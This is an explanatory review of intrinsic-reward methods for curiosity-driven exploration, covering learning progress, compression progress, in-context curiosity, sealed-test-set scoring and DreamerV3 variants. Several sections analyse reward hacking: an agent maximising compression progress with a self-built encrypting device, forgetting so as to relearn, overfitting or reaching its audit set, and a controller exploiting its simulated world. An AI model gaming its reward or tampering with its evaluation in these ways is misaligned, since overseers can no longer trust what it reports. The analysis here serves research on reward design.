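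LPM also had no clear lead in Lava Crossing, a noiseless grid maze where a wrong step is fatal. It succeeded about as often as a reward for prediction error, and both did much better than the other methods. Unnecessary exploration is dangerous in this maze, so one might have expected a reward that fades quickly to do better.

The main Atari test used Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, with the game score as the task reward. Each game had two added idle actions. In the noisy version, choosing one of them replaced the game screen with a random CIFAR-10 photograph. LPM scored highest in four of the six combinations of game and version (clean or noisy). Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The competing method with the best score in the clean version of Space Invaders scored zero in the noisy version.

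These results are good evidence that LPM tolerates noise that the agent can trigger through its own actions, but weaker evidence that it solves hard exploration problems, because random play already earns points in a game such as Space Invaders. The agent can also avoid the noise by choosing other actions, and it loses little by doing so. In the maze, by contrast, an agent had to pass the noisy wall to see all three rooms.

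### Does the reward track information gain?

The paper argues that LPM's reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that observations with a higher reward also teach the agent more. Its main theorem assumes that a model's likelihood depends only on its error:

log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant,

where D is the new data, θ the model's parameters and c a positive number. The theorem's version of the reward is the average log error over the agent's prior beliefs, minus the log error of the model that fits the new data best. Under these assumptions,

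r ≥ IG / c,

where IG is the information gain. The theorem also states that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the reverse holds under an extra condition.

A lower bound does not establish a monotone relation. Suppose c is 1 and an agent assigns probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% to three possible explanations of its world. Observation A makes the first explanation's error 1,000 times smaller than the errors of the other two. Observation B makes the second explanation's error 20 times smaller than the errors of the other two.

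| Observation | Explanation it supports | Reward | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First, with a prior of 50% | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| B | Second, with a prior of 10% | 2.70 | 1.00 |

Both observations satisfy the theorem, but the agent gets more reward from A even though it learns more from B. B changes the agent's beliefs more because it confirms an explanation the agent thought unlikely. The reward also depends on how badly the less accurate explanations fit. In case A, increasing their errors would raise the reward without limit, but the information gain could never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

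The argument for the second network has a separate problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* claims that comparing the new model with one particular old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, so averaging over old models is necessary. The proof requires an old model that fits the new data better than the new model does. But the paper also states that, in practice, the new model has the highest likelihood on those data. No old model can then fit them better, so the negative reward the proof relies on cannot occur.

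The theorem also averages over all the models the agent considers possible, whereas the error network averages a single model's errors over recent transitions. The theoretical reward can never be negative, but the practical one is negative for half of the frames in the static example. The evidence for LPM therefore comes from its experiments. Caron and colleagues proved a stronger result for bonuses based on information gain itself, which fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. Those bonuses require the agent to maintain an approximation of its full range of beliefs, which LPM avoids.

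### When a falling error misses learning

Blad and colleagues point out that a network can learn without an immediate fall in its error. The error sometimes plateaus and then drops abruptly, and it may even rise before it falls. A reward for falling error would be zero on the plateau and negative during the rise, so an agent following it could leave just before a discovery.

They nevertheless found that a simple reward of this type filters noise well. In their test, an agent chose among four groups of CIFAR-10 images, and a network tried to predict each image's label. One group had fixed labels. In the others, each image got a new label every time, drawn from two, three or four possibilities, so 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels were unpredictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent far too much time on the noisiest group, and its average error over training was 23% higher than a randomly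 choosing agent's.

An agent rewarded for how much each group's average error changed matched an agent that chose at random, but its choices fluctuated and it learned more slowly. Blad and colleagues regard LPM as a more stable version of the same approach, though it requires training a second network.

Their own reward, gradient-momentum coupling, looks at the network's weights instead of its error. During training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how the weights should change to reduce the error. The momentum m is a running average of these gradients g:

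m ← βm + (1 − β)g.

If a weight's gradients alternate between +1 and −1, its momentum stays near zero. If they are always +1, its momentum approaches 1. The reward for an example multiplies its gradient by the momentum for each weight, rescales the products and adds up their absolute values. An example therefore earns a large reward when it affects weights that are already changing in a consistent direction.

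With noisy labels, this agent divided its time almost equally among the groups. In the grid mazes, Blad and colleagues replaced only the prediction-error agent's reward. The new agent solved the six-room maze, where the original had lost its advantage. Each result came from 50 runs.

The tests did not include a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, so the main reason for measuring weights instead of errors remains untested. In the labelled-image tests, the simple error-difference reward chose the groups in the same order. Blad and colleagues also did not run LPM in the grid mazes. Like other progress rewards, theirs cannot distinguish useful learning from memorising arbitrary facts.

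### Measuring progress without retraining

All of these agents must train a network while they explore, and their reward depends on how that training goes. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (June 2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked whether a pretrained sequence model could supply the reward instead. Such a model reads the history of an episode and predicts the next observation. After training on many related environments, it can adapt to a new one by reading more of the history, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

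In their theory, θ stands for the unknown rules of the current environment, h for the history so far, and s for the next observation. The sequence model gives s the probability ρ(s | h). The simplest reward is surprise, or −log ρ(s | h), which is the observation's code length. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that its expected value has two parts:

E[surprise] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ).

One part of the agent's predictive uncertainty is the expected information gain about the rules. The other is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the rules exactly.

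A biased coin illustrates the formula. The agent knows that the coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The first toss has an expected surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are information about the coin's bias and 0.47 are noise. After many tosses, the agent knows the bias, so the information falls to zero, but the noise remains 0.47 bits per toss. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore has a reason to toss the coin forever.

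The sequence model makes another reward possible. The system can hide one observation from the history and check how much worse the model then predicts everything that follows:

r_sum = Σ [log ρ(s′ | h′) − log ρ(s′ | h′ without s)],

where the sum runs over all later observations s′ in the episode, each with its own history h′. If the hidden observation was static, later predictions barely change and the reward is close to zero. If it revealed how a door works, the model predicts later doors better with it than without it.

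### Why this cannot work in every environment

The reward r_sum has its own error when one state affects the next. Suppose an agent already knows that a ball moves one step left or right at random. Seeing the ball near the left wall helps the agent predict that the ball will still be near that wall a moment later. The agent earns a reward for this observation but learns nothing from it about how the ball moves. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this extra reward does not vanish in longer episodes. A second error term lowers the reward because later observations may supply the same information as the hidden one, but this term vanishes as the episode grows.

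They also prove a more general limit. For any reward calculated from a finite number of the sequence model's predictions on parts of the history, there is an environment in which the reward's expected value differs from the information gain. The result covers environments with some randomness and some connection between successive states.

The proof uses a world with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the state changes with probability θ, which is fixed but unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. If a sequence of Q states contains k changes, its probability is

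½ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)^(Q−1−k) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) describes the agent's initial beliefs about θ. Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of θ up to Q − 1. The probabilities of all such sequences therefore depend only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to that power. Two sets of beliefs can share all of these averages and still differ in other ways. A reward that uses only Q steps then has the same expected value under both, even if the information gain differs.

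With two steps, the expected reward depends only on the average of θ. Suppose the agent knows that θ is 0.25 in one world, while in another θ is either 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, which also averages 0.25. The chance of a change on the first step is 25% in both worlds, so a reward based on two states has the same expected value in each. But the agent has nothing to learn about θ in the first world, while the first step in the second gives it about 0.09 bits of information about θ on average.

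The theorem rules out a reward that is exactly right in every environment. It does not show how large the error is in any particular environment, and a slightly biased reward may still guide an agent well. It also does not directly apply to LPM, which changes the weights of its model. Elmoznino and colleagues found that the limit can be avoided in theory by making episodes ever longer and leaving an ever longer gap between an observation and the predictions used to judge it. They consider this impractical because the sequence model would have to make predictions across long stretches of missing observations.

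### Experiments that start afresh

The results are better when the outcome of each action depends on the hidden rules and the action but not on the previous state. This setting is called Bayesian experimental design. It applies to a chemist who starts every experiment with fresh samples, and to a program that chooses which picture to have labelled next.

The unwanted extra term in r_sum then disappears. The system can also compute r_dl, a version of Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, without retraining. It gives the sequence model the latest result and computes how likely the same result would be if the agent repeated the same action. The progress is the increase over the original probability. In an ordinary environment this new probability is meaningless, because the world has changed and the agent cannot repeat the action from the same state.

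On average, the two rewards lie on either side of the information gain:

E[r_sum] ≤ I(s; θ | h) ≤ E[r_dl].

The information gain from the first toss of the coin is 0.53 bits. After one head, the probability of another rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so r_dl is 0.71 bits. r_sum averages 0.32 bits if only one more toss follows, and rises towards 0.53 with more tosses. The error of r_dl also shrinks as the agent gains experience, but by then the information gain is approaching zero. In principle, r_sum is therefore more useful than r_dl in long episodes.

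Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of this kind. In the first, the agent measured an unknown function at points on a square divided like a checkerboard, with some tiles giving noisy measurements. The policy trained on surprise favored the noisy tiles and learned less about the function than a random policy. Policies trained on r_sum and r_dl did as well as one rewarded directly for how well the collected data predicted the function elsewhere.

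The second environment was Mastermind, where the player guesses a secret sequence of colours and learns how many are right. The third was Alchemy, where the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. Without noise, surprise worked about as well as the progress rewards in Mastermind and was among the best rewards in Alchemy. The researchers then added an "evil" colour or stone that made some results random. With this noise, surprise did worse than random choice in both games, while r_sum and r_dl remained effective. Neither of these two rewards was best everywhere, so r_sum's theoretical advantage did not appear consistently.

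None of the tests used images, and all three met the condition that nothing carries over. A moving robot does not meet it, because its position at one moment largely determines what its camera shows at the next. The sequence model must also have trained on environments similar to the new one. Its training data came from random actions, so its predictions may be less reliable on histories that a curious policy produces but random actions rarely do. The system also calculates r_sum only after an episode ends, and the model can read only a limited length of history. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that an agent with a single long life might still have to update the weights occasionally.

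## Data produced to be compressed, and rewards scored on a fixed test set

An agent rewarded for compression progress ignores static because static never gets easier to compress. But some data look like static until the agent learns one short secret, and then compress to almost nothing. An agent that could get such data at will could keep making compression progress without learning anything useful about the world.

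Two people raised this objection in 2009. Steve Rayhawk described one version to Moshe Looks, a Google researcher, who published it in 2010. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put another version to Schmidhuber after Schmidhuber's talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI.

### A device that encrypts data and then reveals the key

MIRI's *AI Alignment* is the transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016 (MIRI stands for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the only goal an advanced AI would need, on the grounds that science and art both improve compression. Yudkowsky replied that a machine for encrypting data would satisfy this goal better than either. *unforeseen maximum*, an article on the website LessWrong, gives more detail about the device. It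 would work like this:

1. The device generates a random secret key, which the agent cannot see.
2. It uses the key to encrypt a very regular stream, such as a long run of 1s, and shows the agent the result.
3. The agent cannot break the cipher, so its compressor has to store the stream as noise, at about full length.
4. The device reveals the key.
5. The compressor can now store the whole stream as a key, a decryption program and an instruction to repeat the digit 1. The agent's reward is almost the full length of the stream.
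6. The device generates a new key and starts again.

Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new compressors must encode the same record does not prevent this, because the record is the same and the new compressor does encode it better.

In the earlier example, a frame of static took 100,000 bits and a blank wall took 100. An encrypted picture of a blank wall would take 100,000 bits before the agent had the key and about 100 afterwards, so every frame would earn the agent about 99,900 bits. The new room in that example earned it a single reward of 40,000 bits.

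Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows why hardly any other scene could earn more. Let sₜ be the number of bits the old compressor needs for the observation at step t, before it has learned from it. The old compressor's score on the longer record is then its previous score plus sₜ. In the sum of all rewards, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. If the record starts out empty, the sum is

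total reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) − final code length of the record.

This total is largest when everything the agent sees looks random at first but turns out to be trivial. The encrypting device comes very close to this case.

The LessWrong article uses the case as an example of an unforeseen maximum, an option that scores higher on a stated goal than anything its designer had in mind. It suggests that Schmidhuber overlooked the device because it was strange and he would not have wanted it himself. It also warns that forbidding one such option may lead the agent to a similar one. If a designer penalised encryption, for instance, the agent might build a machine that scrambled pictures according to a hidden rule and then displayed the rule.

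### What the agent would need to be able to do

The agent has to build or find the device and anticipate the reward. Anticipating it may be fairly easy, because the device is like an endless supply of Schmidhuber's red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn. An agent that found the device by accident could learn to stay with it.

The compressor must also be able to use the key by running the decryption algorithm in its decoder. The image compressors in the earlier experiments could not do this. A set of eight prototypes, or a small network that predicts pixels from their neighbours, would keep storing the encrypted frames as noise after the key appeared. The good behaviour of the agents in those experiments is therefore not evidence against the objection.

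Simpler devices may be enough to exploit simpler compressors. Suppose a screen shows one arbitrary pattern a few hundred times and then switches to another. A network that learns slowly needs many bits to encode each pattern at first and few once it has memorised it, so the agent earns some reward for compression progress on each new pattern. This source of reward is limited if the agent scores its compressor on the whole record, because a network of fixed size eventually has to forget old patterns to store new ones.

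The device must also hide the key from the agent until the end. Schmidhuber's record includes the agent's actions, so if the agent typed in the key itself, a strong compressor could use the key from the start and the stream would never look random. This explains why Yudkowsky's device generates its own key.

### How much a secret seed is worth

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Moshe Looks, 2010) presents Rayhawk's version, which uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that does not know the seed needs about 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence. Once it reads the seed, it needs only about n bits, plus a fixed number for the generator program. With a 30-bit seed, the storage needed falls from about 1.07 billion bits to about 30,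 plus the program.

Whether this earns a reward depends on how the agent scores its compressor. If the score counts only the length of the program, the agent does not need to know the seed. A short program can try every seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence, then generate the rest. The agent must store that beginning, which takes about as much space as the seed. Learning the seed therefore brings no progress, so the objection does not apply.

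Schmidhuber's other measure adds the logarithm of the running time. Testing all 2ⁿ seeds takes about n·2ⁿ steps, whose base-2 logarithm is n + log₂ n. An agent that knows the seed still needs about 2ⁿ steps to write out the sequence, whose logarithm is n. The seed is therefore worth only about log₂ n bits, or roughly 5 bits when n is 30.

The figure is so small because the sequence is as long as the number of possible seeds. With a 256-bit key and one gigabyte of data, the same calculation gives about 231 bits, which is still negligible beside the 8 billion bits of the data.

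No physical agent could run this search, which would take about 2²⁶⁴ steps for the 256-bit key. A real agent has to store the whole gigabyte until it receives the key, and then collects nearly the full 8 billion bits as a reward. As Looks points out, the reward is safe only for agents with enough computing power to test every seed, but Schmidhuber designed it for a "computationally limited" observer.

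### Looks's two caveats

Looks concludes that compression progress alone does not make something interesting to people. He proposes weighting progress by the importance of the data. Progress on a pseudorandom sequence would have a weight of zero, while progress on books or pictures of human faces would count. He argues that human curiosity already works this way. People care about faces and personal relationships, and he thinks even music and mathematics interest them because both are rooted in bodily experience.

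The weights would remove the incentive to build an encrypting device, but a designer has to supply them and so decide in advance what is worth learning. This makes weighted compression progress less general than the original, and Looks admits that it is also less elegant.

A large language model might be able to supply such weights. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the assumption that the model has learned human judgement from its training text. They accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise far. A machine may learn nothing from a task that teaches a person something, and the language model is not especially good at predicting what it could itself still learn to compress. These are good reasons not to use it as the only measure of interest, but a rough approximation of human priorities might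 be enough to rule out an encrypting device, which is a much easier task.

Looks's other caveat concerns how people value future rewards. In standard theory, a reward r that arrives t units of time from now is worth rγᵗ today, where γ lies between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting. But considerable evidence indicates that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, at a rate closer to

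r / (1 + t).

A hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preference because time has passed. Suppose it can have 5 units of reward after 10 minutes or 8 units after 12 minutes. At first these are worth 5/11 (0.45) and 8/13 (0.62), so it prefers to wait for the larger reward. Ten minutes later they are worth 5 and 8/3 (2.67), so it takes the smaller one. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 prefers the larger reward at both times.

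According to Schmidhuber, someone looking at a complicated painting should direct their attention to maximise the new patterns they can quickly learn. *Looks* objects that people cannot follow such a plan, because they will choose details that give quicker pleasure and use up their enjoyment too soon. It suggests that the most satisfying works of art limit how fast the viewer can consume them, but offers no experiment to test this idea. The objection mainly challenges Schmidhuber's theory of human taste, because an artificial agent can use exponential discounting, as reinforcement learning algorithms ordinarily do.

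Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the subject with him, but neither he nor the two accounts of the exchange at the Singularity Summit report a reply from Schmidhuber. The objection is convincing against the claim that compression progress could be an advanced agent's only goal. It is weaker against a modest exploration bonus added to a task reward, because an agent that spends its time with the device gives up the task reward.

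### Scoring progress on data the agent cannot choose

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) let the agent train on any data but base its reward only on a fixed test set. The agent can't choose or alter the test data, and it can inspect them only through the feedback that the designers allow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

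Let θₜ be the model's weights after step t and E(θₜ) its average loss on the test data. The loss here is the code length of the correct answer. The reward is the fall in this loss:

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ).

The reward is signed, meaning that the agent loses reward when its model gets worse. Over three steps, the rewards add up to

(E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)) + (E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)) + (E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)) = E(θ₀) − E(θ₃).

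In the sum of the rewards, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total reward after T steps is therefore the first loss minus the last, E(θ₀) − E(θ_T). If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.4, then up to 1.7 and down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5. They add up to 0.8, which is 2.0 − 1.2.

If the loss cannot fall below E_min, the total reward cannot exceed E(θ₀) − E_min. So no policy can keep accumulating reward while its model stays the same or gets worse.

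Scoring the compressor on a fixed test set removes the incentive to use an encrypting device, unless the device's output is in the test set. The total under Schmidhuber's reward included the sum s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T, which the agent could inflate by looking at data that seemed random at first. The initial test loss replaces that sum, and the agent cannot influence it. Scoring on the test set also takes less computation than scoring on the full record, because the test set does not grow with the agent's history.

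### Finite test sets and the limit on noise

E is the average loss over everything the test is supposed to represent. In practice, the system has only n test examples, and their average loss Ê may be too high or too low. Let Δ be the largest difference between Ê and E for any model the agent could reach. At worst, the sample makes the first model look worse than it is by Δ and the last model look better by Δ:

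Ê(θ₀) ≤ E(θ₀) + Δ and Ê(θ_T) ≥ E(θ_T) − Δ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

If Δ is 0.05, for example, the agent can collect at most 0.1 units of reward for progress it has not made. This limit holds for any number of steps because the intermediate errors cancel.

For a finite number N of possible models and a loss between 0 and R, a standard result gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

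Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 possible models, 512 test examples, a maximum loss of 4.6 and 95% confidence, Δ is at most 0.47. The agent could then collect up to 0.94 units of false progress, about a fifth of the maximum loss. A hundred times as many examples would reduce the limit on false progress to 0.094. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, the actual deviation shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5. They note that the formula's constant is too pessimistic.

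The bound becomes useless if the model can memorise the test set, because the measured loss may then fall to zero while the true loss stays high. An agent can overfit a test set even if it never sees the examples, by trying many changes to its model and keeping those that raise its score. Designers can reduce this risk by using fresh examples or giving the agent less precise feedback.

Mittal and Gupta also prove a limit on what an agent can gain from noise. If the outcome Y is partly random even when the input X is known, then

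E(θ) = H(Y | X) + KL,

where H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y once X is known, and KL is the extra cost of the model's wrong probabilities, which cannot be negative. The loss on noise therefore cannot fall below H(Y | X), and the total reward from it cannot exceed E(θ₀) − H(Y | X).

A grid cell whose colour is chosen uniformly at random from ten has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the model initially gives one colour a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%, its average loss is 5.99 bits, so learning that all ten are equally likely earns a reward of 2.67 bits. After that, the cell gives no further reward, whereas a reward for prediction error would still be 3.32 bits each time the agent looked at it.

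Mittal and Gupta used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the cancellation, the 2Δ bound and the limit on noise.

### Two changes that break the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the system discards negative progress. Suppose a model alternates between state a, with a test loss of 1.0, and state b, with a test loss of 1.5.

| Step | Change in loss | Signed reward | Reward without negative values |
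|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| b to a | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Full cycle | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

After 100 cycles, the model is back where it started, but an agent that isn't penalized when the model gets worse has collected 50 units of reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to forget things so that it can learn them again. In Mittal and Gupta's test of such a cycle, the reward without negative values averaged 1.417, while the signed total was −0.072 because the model had become slightly worse.

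This design issue arises in practice. Ostrovski and colleagues, for example, set negative gains to zero in their Atari system with PixelCNN, although they measured gains on single game screens rather than on a fixed test set.

The guarantee also fails if the agent scores its progress on the data it has just chosen to train on, because the test then changes at every step and the intermediate losses no longer cancel. Mittal and Gupta illustrate this with a two-part model. The first part determines the loss on the fixed test set, and the second determines the loss on the agent's own data. If the agent keeps improving the second part while the first gets worse, it earns a reward at every step even though its test loss rises.

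In their experiment with the two lower settings for how biased the agent's data were, total progress was between 29 and 30 on the agent's own data and 0.72 to 0.74 on the fixed test set. Measuring progress on the agent's own data therefore overstated it by a factor of about 40. At the highest bias setting, the model's performance on the fixed test set got slightly worse.

Schmidhuber's original reward and Learning Progress Monitoring both score the agent on its own observations, so neither has this guarantee. Either may still work, because an agent can explore well with a reward that overstates its progress, as long as the reward is higher where the agent has more to learn.

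### Choosing among 32 kinds of task

Mittal and Gupta tested the reward on a program that chooses which of 32 sources of training examples to practise on at each step. The program does not move through a world or see through a camera. Twenty-four of the sources generate puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another, and eight generate random noise. The grids are padded to 30 by 30 cells, and a neural network learns to predict the transformed grid.

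The program chooses sources with a standard algorithm called EXP3, which keeps a weight for each source. It usually chooses sources in proportion to their weights and occasionally chooses one at random. A source's weight rises when training on it earns a positive reward and falls when the reward is negative. The researchers ran each method for 5,000 training steps with 20 random seeds. The table shows the average accuracy on the active cells of the test grids and how often each method chose noise.

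| Method | Accuracy | Share of choices spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable tasks (reference) | 0.391 | 0 |
| Signed progress on the test set | 0.387 | 0.219 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 0.250 |
| Each source in turn | 0.371 | 0.250 |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 0.371 | 0.251 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) | 0.347 | 0.179 |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 0.504 |

With the reward for prediction error, the program spent half its time on noise. Signed progress did much better, but its advantage over uniform random choice was only 0.011. The reference method, which was given the identities of the noise sources in advance, beat random choice by 0.015, so this experiment left little room for improvement. On the test loss, which the new reward directly measures, signed progress and RND were nearly equal, at 1.748 and 1.751.

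Avoiding noise also probably explains little of the 0.011 lead. Signed progress reduced the share of time spent on noise by only 3.1 percentage points compared with random choice. Avoiding noise altogether cut that share by 25 points and raised accuracy by 0.015. If accuracy rises in proportion to the time saved, 3.1 points would account for about 0.002 of the lead. The rest would have to come from choosing better among the learnable tasks.

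The result for ICM supports this interpretation. ICM rewards prediction error in a code that the system learns by inferring actions from their results. It spent less time on noise than signed progress did (17.9% against 21.9%) but was less accurate than random choice, so it must have divided its time among the learnable tasks badly. Mittal and Gupta call the accuracy lead narrow and consider time spent on noise the more robust difference, but the ICM figure undermines that claim.

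The comparison also favours the new reward because that reward uses test examples of the tasks on which the researchers later judge the network, while the rewards for error and novelty use only the training examples. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this extra information. It would be useful to know how the method performs when its test set covers only half of the tasks.

Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers either. In a separate test, Mittal and Gupta changed how confident the model was without changing any of its choices. This changed the loss but not the accuracy. An agent can therefore earn a reward for making its probabilities more realistic, which improves compression but may not affect what the agent does.

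### Who chooses the test set

The guarantee applies only to what the test set represents. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the test set may leave out things that matter to the system's users, and that an agent with a valid score isn't necessarily safe. They also warn that using the method without a properly protected test set could create false confidence.

An agent exploring an unfamiliar building poses a more basic difficulty, because a representative test set would contain pictures of rooms that nobody has photographed yet. Sending someone to photograph them would mean doing much of the exploration in advance. Pictures of other, similar buildings might work, but the agent would then get little reward for learning about anything unique to this one. It might earn nothing for exploring a laboratory full of unusual equipment, even if that were the most informative room in the building.

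Learning about that room could even reduce the agent's reward. Neural networks forget, so an agent that studied the laboratory might become less accurate on ordinary offices. If the test set contained only offices, the agent would have a reason to avoid the laboratory. The negative rewards that stop it from gaining reward by forgetting can therefore also discourage it from exploring.

The test set also has to stay out of the agent's reach, and the theorem assumes that it does. This is easy to arrange for a program that chooses among 32 sources of puzzles. It would be much harder for the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind, which could build its own encryption devices and might also find a way to reach the computer that holds the test set.

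### Exploring with a limited supply of reward

The total reward is limited, so the average reward per step must approach zero as the number of steps grows. In the experiment, the loss could not exceed about 4.6, so the agent could earn at most about 4.6 units in total. That averages less than 0.001 per step over 5,000 steps and less than a millionth per step over five million.

This helps an agent that has a task, because it avoids the permanent change to the best policy that Caron and colleagues warned about. But it seriously restricts an agent that is supposed to keep exploring without a task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber observe that many objectives are not rich enough to support open-ended learning. Once an agent has learned everything the test set can measure, it has no reason to keep exploring, even if most of the world is still unknown to it.

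A designer could keep the reward going by replacing the test set from time to time. Each new set would provide another limited supply of reward and allow up to another 2Δ for false progress. For an agent that is the first to enter an environment, the obvious source of new examples is its own camera, which would give the agent some control over the test. If it spent enough time in front of an encrypting device, encrypted frames would end up in the test set, and it could earn reward by obtaining the key.

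## A 2026 comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards in one learning system

Most earlier experiments combined one reward with one compressor, so they do not show whether the reward would work as well with a different compressor. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards with three ways of learning a compact state from observations. All the agents used versions of the DreamerV3 learning system. The researchers judged each reward by how useful the resulting world model was for later tasks.

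### From a 32-number code to a simulated game

DreamerV3 follows the approach Ha and Schmidhuber took in 2018. In a car-racing game, their autoencoder reduced each 64-by-64-pixel colour image to a code of 32 numbers. A recurrent network with a memory of 256 numbers predicted the probabilities of the next code. The controller calculated steering, acceleration and braking, each as a weighted sum of the code and the memory plus a constant. It therefore had 3 × (32 + 256 + 1) = 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the autoencoder and the recurrent network together.

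The controller averaged 906 points when it received both the image code and the recurrent network's memory, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. It averaged 632 and wobbled on the track when it received only the image code. The memory helped because the recurrent network has to keep track of movement to predict the next code.

In a Doom scenario, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's simulation, where it found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When they made the simulation almost deterministic, the controller survived for 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than a random policy's 210. Adding randomness made the simulation harder to exploit. With the best amount of randomness, the controller survived for 918 simulated steps and 1,092 real ones.

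The world model learned from 10,000 runs with random actions, which was enough for these simple games. For harder environments, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between exploration and further training, with an intrinsic reward to guide the exploration. They suggested rewarding either improvement in compression quality, which is compression progress, or the world model's prediction loss. They did not test either reward.

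### How DreamerV3 learns a state

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3 as a general algorithm that needs no separate tuning for each type of task. At every time step, its world model does the following:

1. It updates a memory h from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action.
2. It predicts the new code z from h, before it receives the image.
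3. It receives the image x and encodes it, with the help of h, as the actual code z.
4. It rebuilds the image from h and z.

The state consists of h and z. In the version Keller and colleagues used for image-based games, z had 32 variables, each with 64 possible values. A choice among 64 values takes 6 bits, so each new image could add at most 192 bits to the state, compared with 98,304 bits for the uncompressed image. The memory holds 8,192 numbers, but an image can affect it only through z.

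The main part of the training loss has two terms,

−ln p(x | h, z) + KL.

The first term is the number of nats needed to encode the image once the state is known, which amounts to reconstruction error. The second is the number needed for the code, given the prediction from step 2. If the encoder is practically certain that a variable has a particular value, and the prediction gave that value a probability of 25%, the variable adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Because DreamerV3's loss includes both terms, it is close to a code length for what the agent sees. The match is inexact because the algorithm weights the terms differently and stops reducing the second term once it falls below 1 nat. The loss also leaves out the size of the model.

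The policy learns from imagined sequences, each starting from a state in the agent's stored experience. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and its reward, and the process repeats. In the 2026 study, each sequence lasted 15 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow.

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. But Bierling (2025) points out in *DreamerV3-XP* that the algorithm's exploration depends entirely on task rewards. An agent that never receives a task reward therefore needs some other incentive to explore.

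### Rebuilding images or predicting embeddings

Keller and colleagues compared the original DreamerV3 with two variants that have no image decoder. These variants train the state using the encoder's embedding, the list of numbers the encoder produces from an image.

| System | What the state has to do |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Rebuild the current image |
| NE-Dreamer | Predict the embedding of the next image, using the history of states and actions |
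| R2-Dreamer | Match the embedding of the current image after a simple linear transformation |

Without a decoder, a system could make its task trivial by giving every image the same embedding. Both variants prevent this with a redundancy-reduction loss,

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²,

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between number i of the prediction and number j of the actual embedding. A number that never changes has no correlation with anything and costs a full point in the first sum. The second sum discourages duplicates. If an embedding consisted of 256 copies of one perfectly predicted number, the first sum would be zero, but the second would cost about 33 points.

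Like the iCub's slow features, these states don't have to contain enough information to rebuild an image. This could be an advantage, because they can leave out irrelevant details such as wallpaper. Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder, which was trained to rebuild images, kept the brick walls in Doom but lost road tiles that mattered in the racing game.

The three systems also use different additional networks and loss weights, so Keller and colleagues describe the test as a comparison of complete strategies rather than of three loss functions.

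### Separate policies for exploring and for tasks

The 24 rewards fall into three families. Nine are curiosity rewards, which are based on a model's error, uncertainty or progress. Four are entropy rewards, which the agent gets for reaching rarely visited states. Eleven are competency rewards, which it gets for having control over outcomes or learning skills that an observer could tell apart.

Each reward has its own module, which takes the world model's memory h as input. The module trains on the agent's real experience, but it scores imagined sequences to train the exploration policy. The policy can therefore learn to seek out places with a high predicted reward before the agent has visited them. A reward affects the world model only through the experience that the exploration policy collects.

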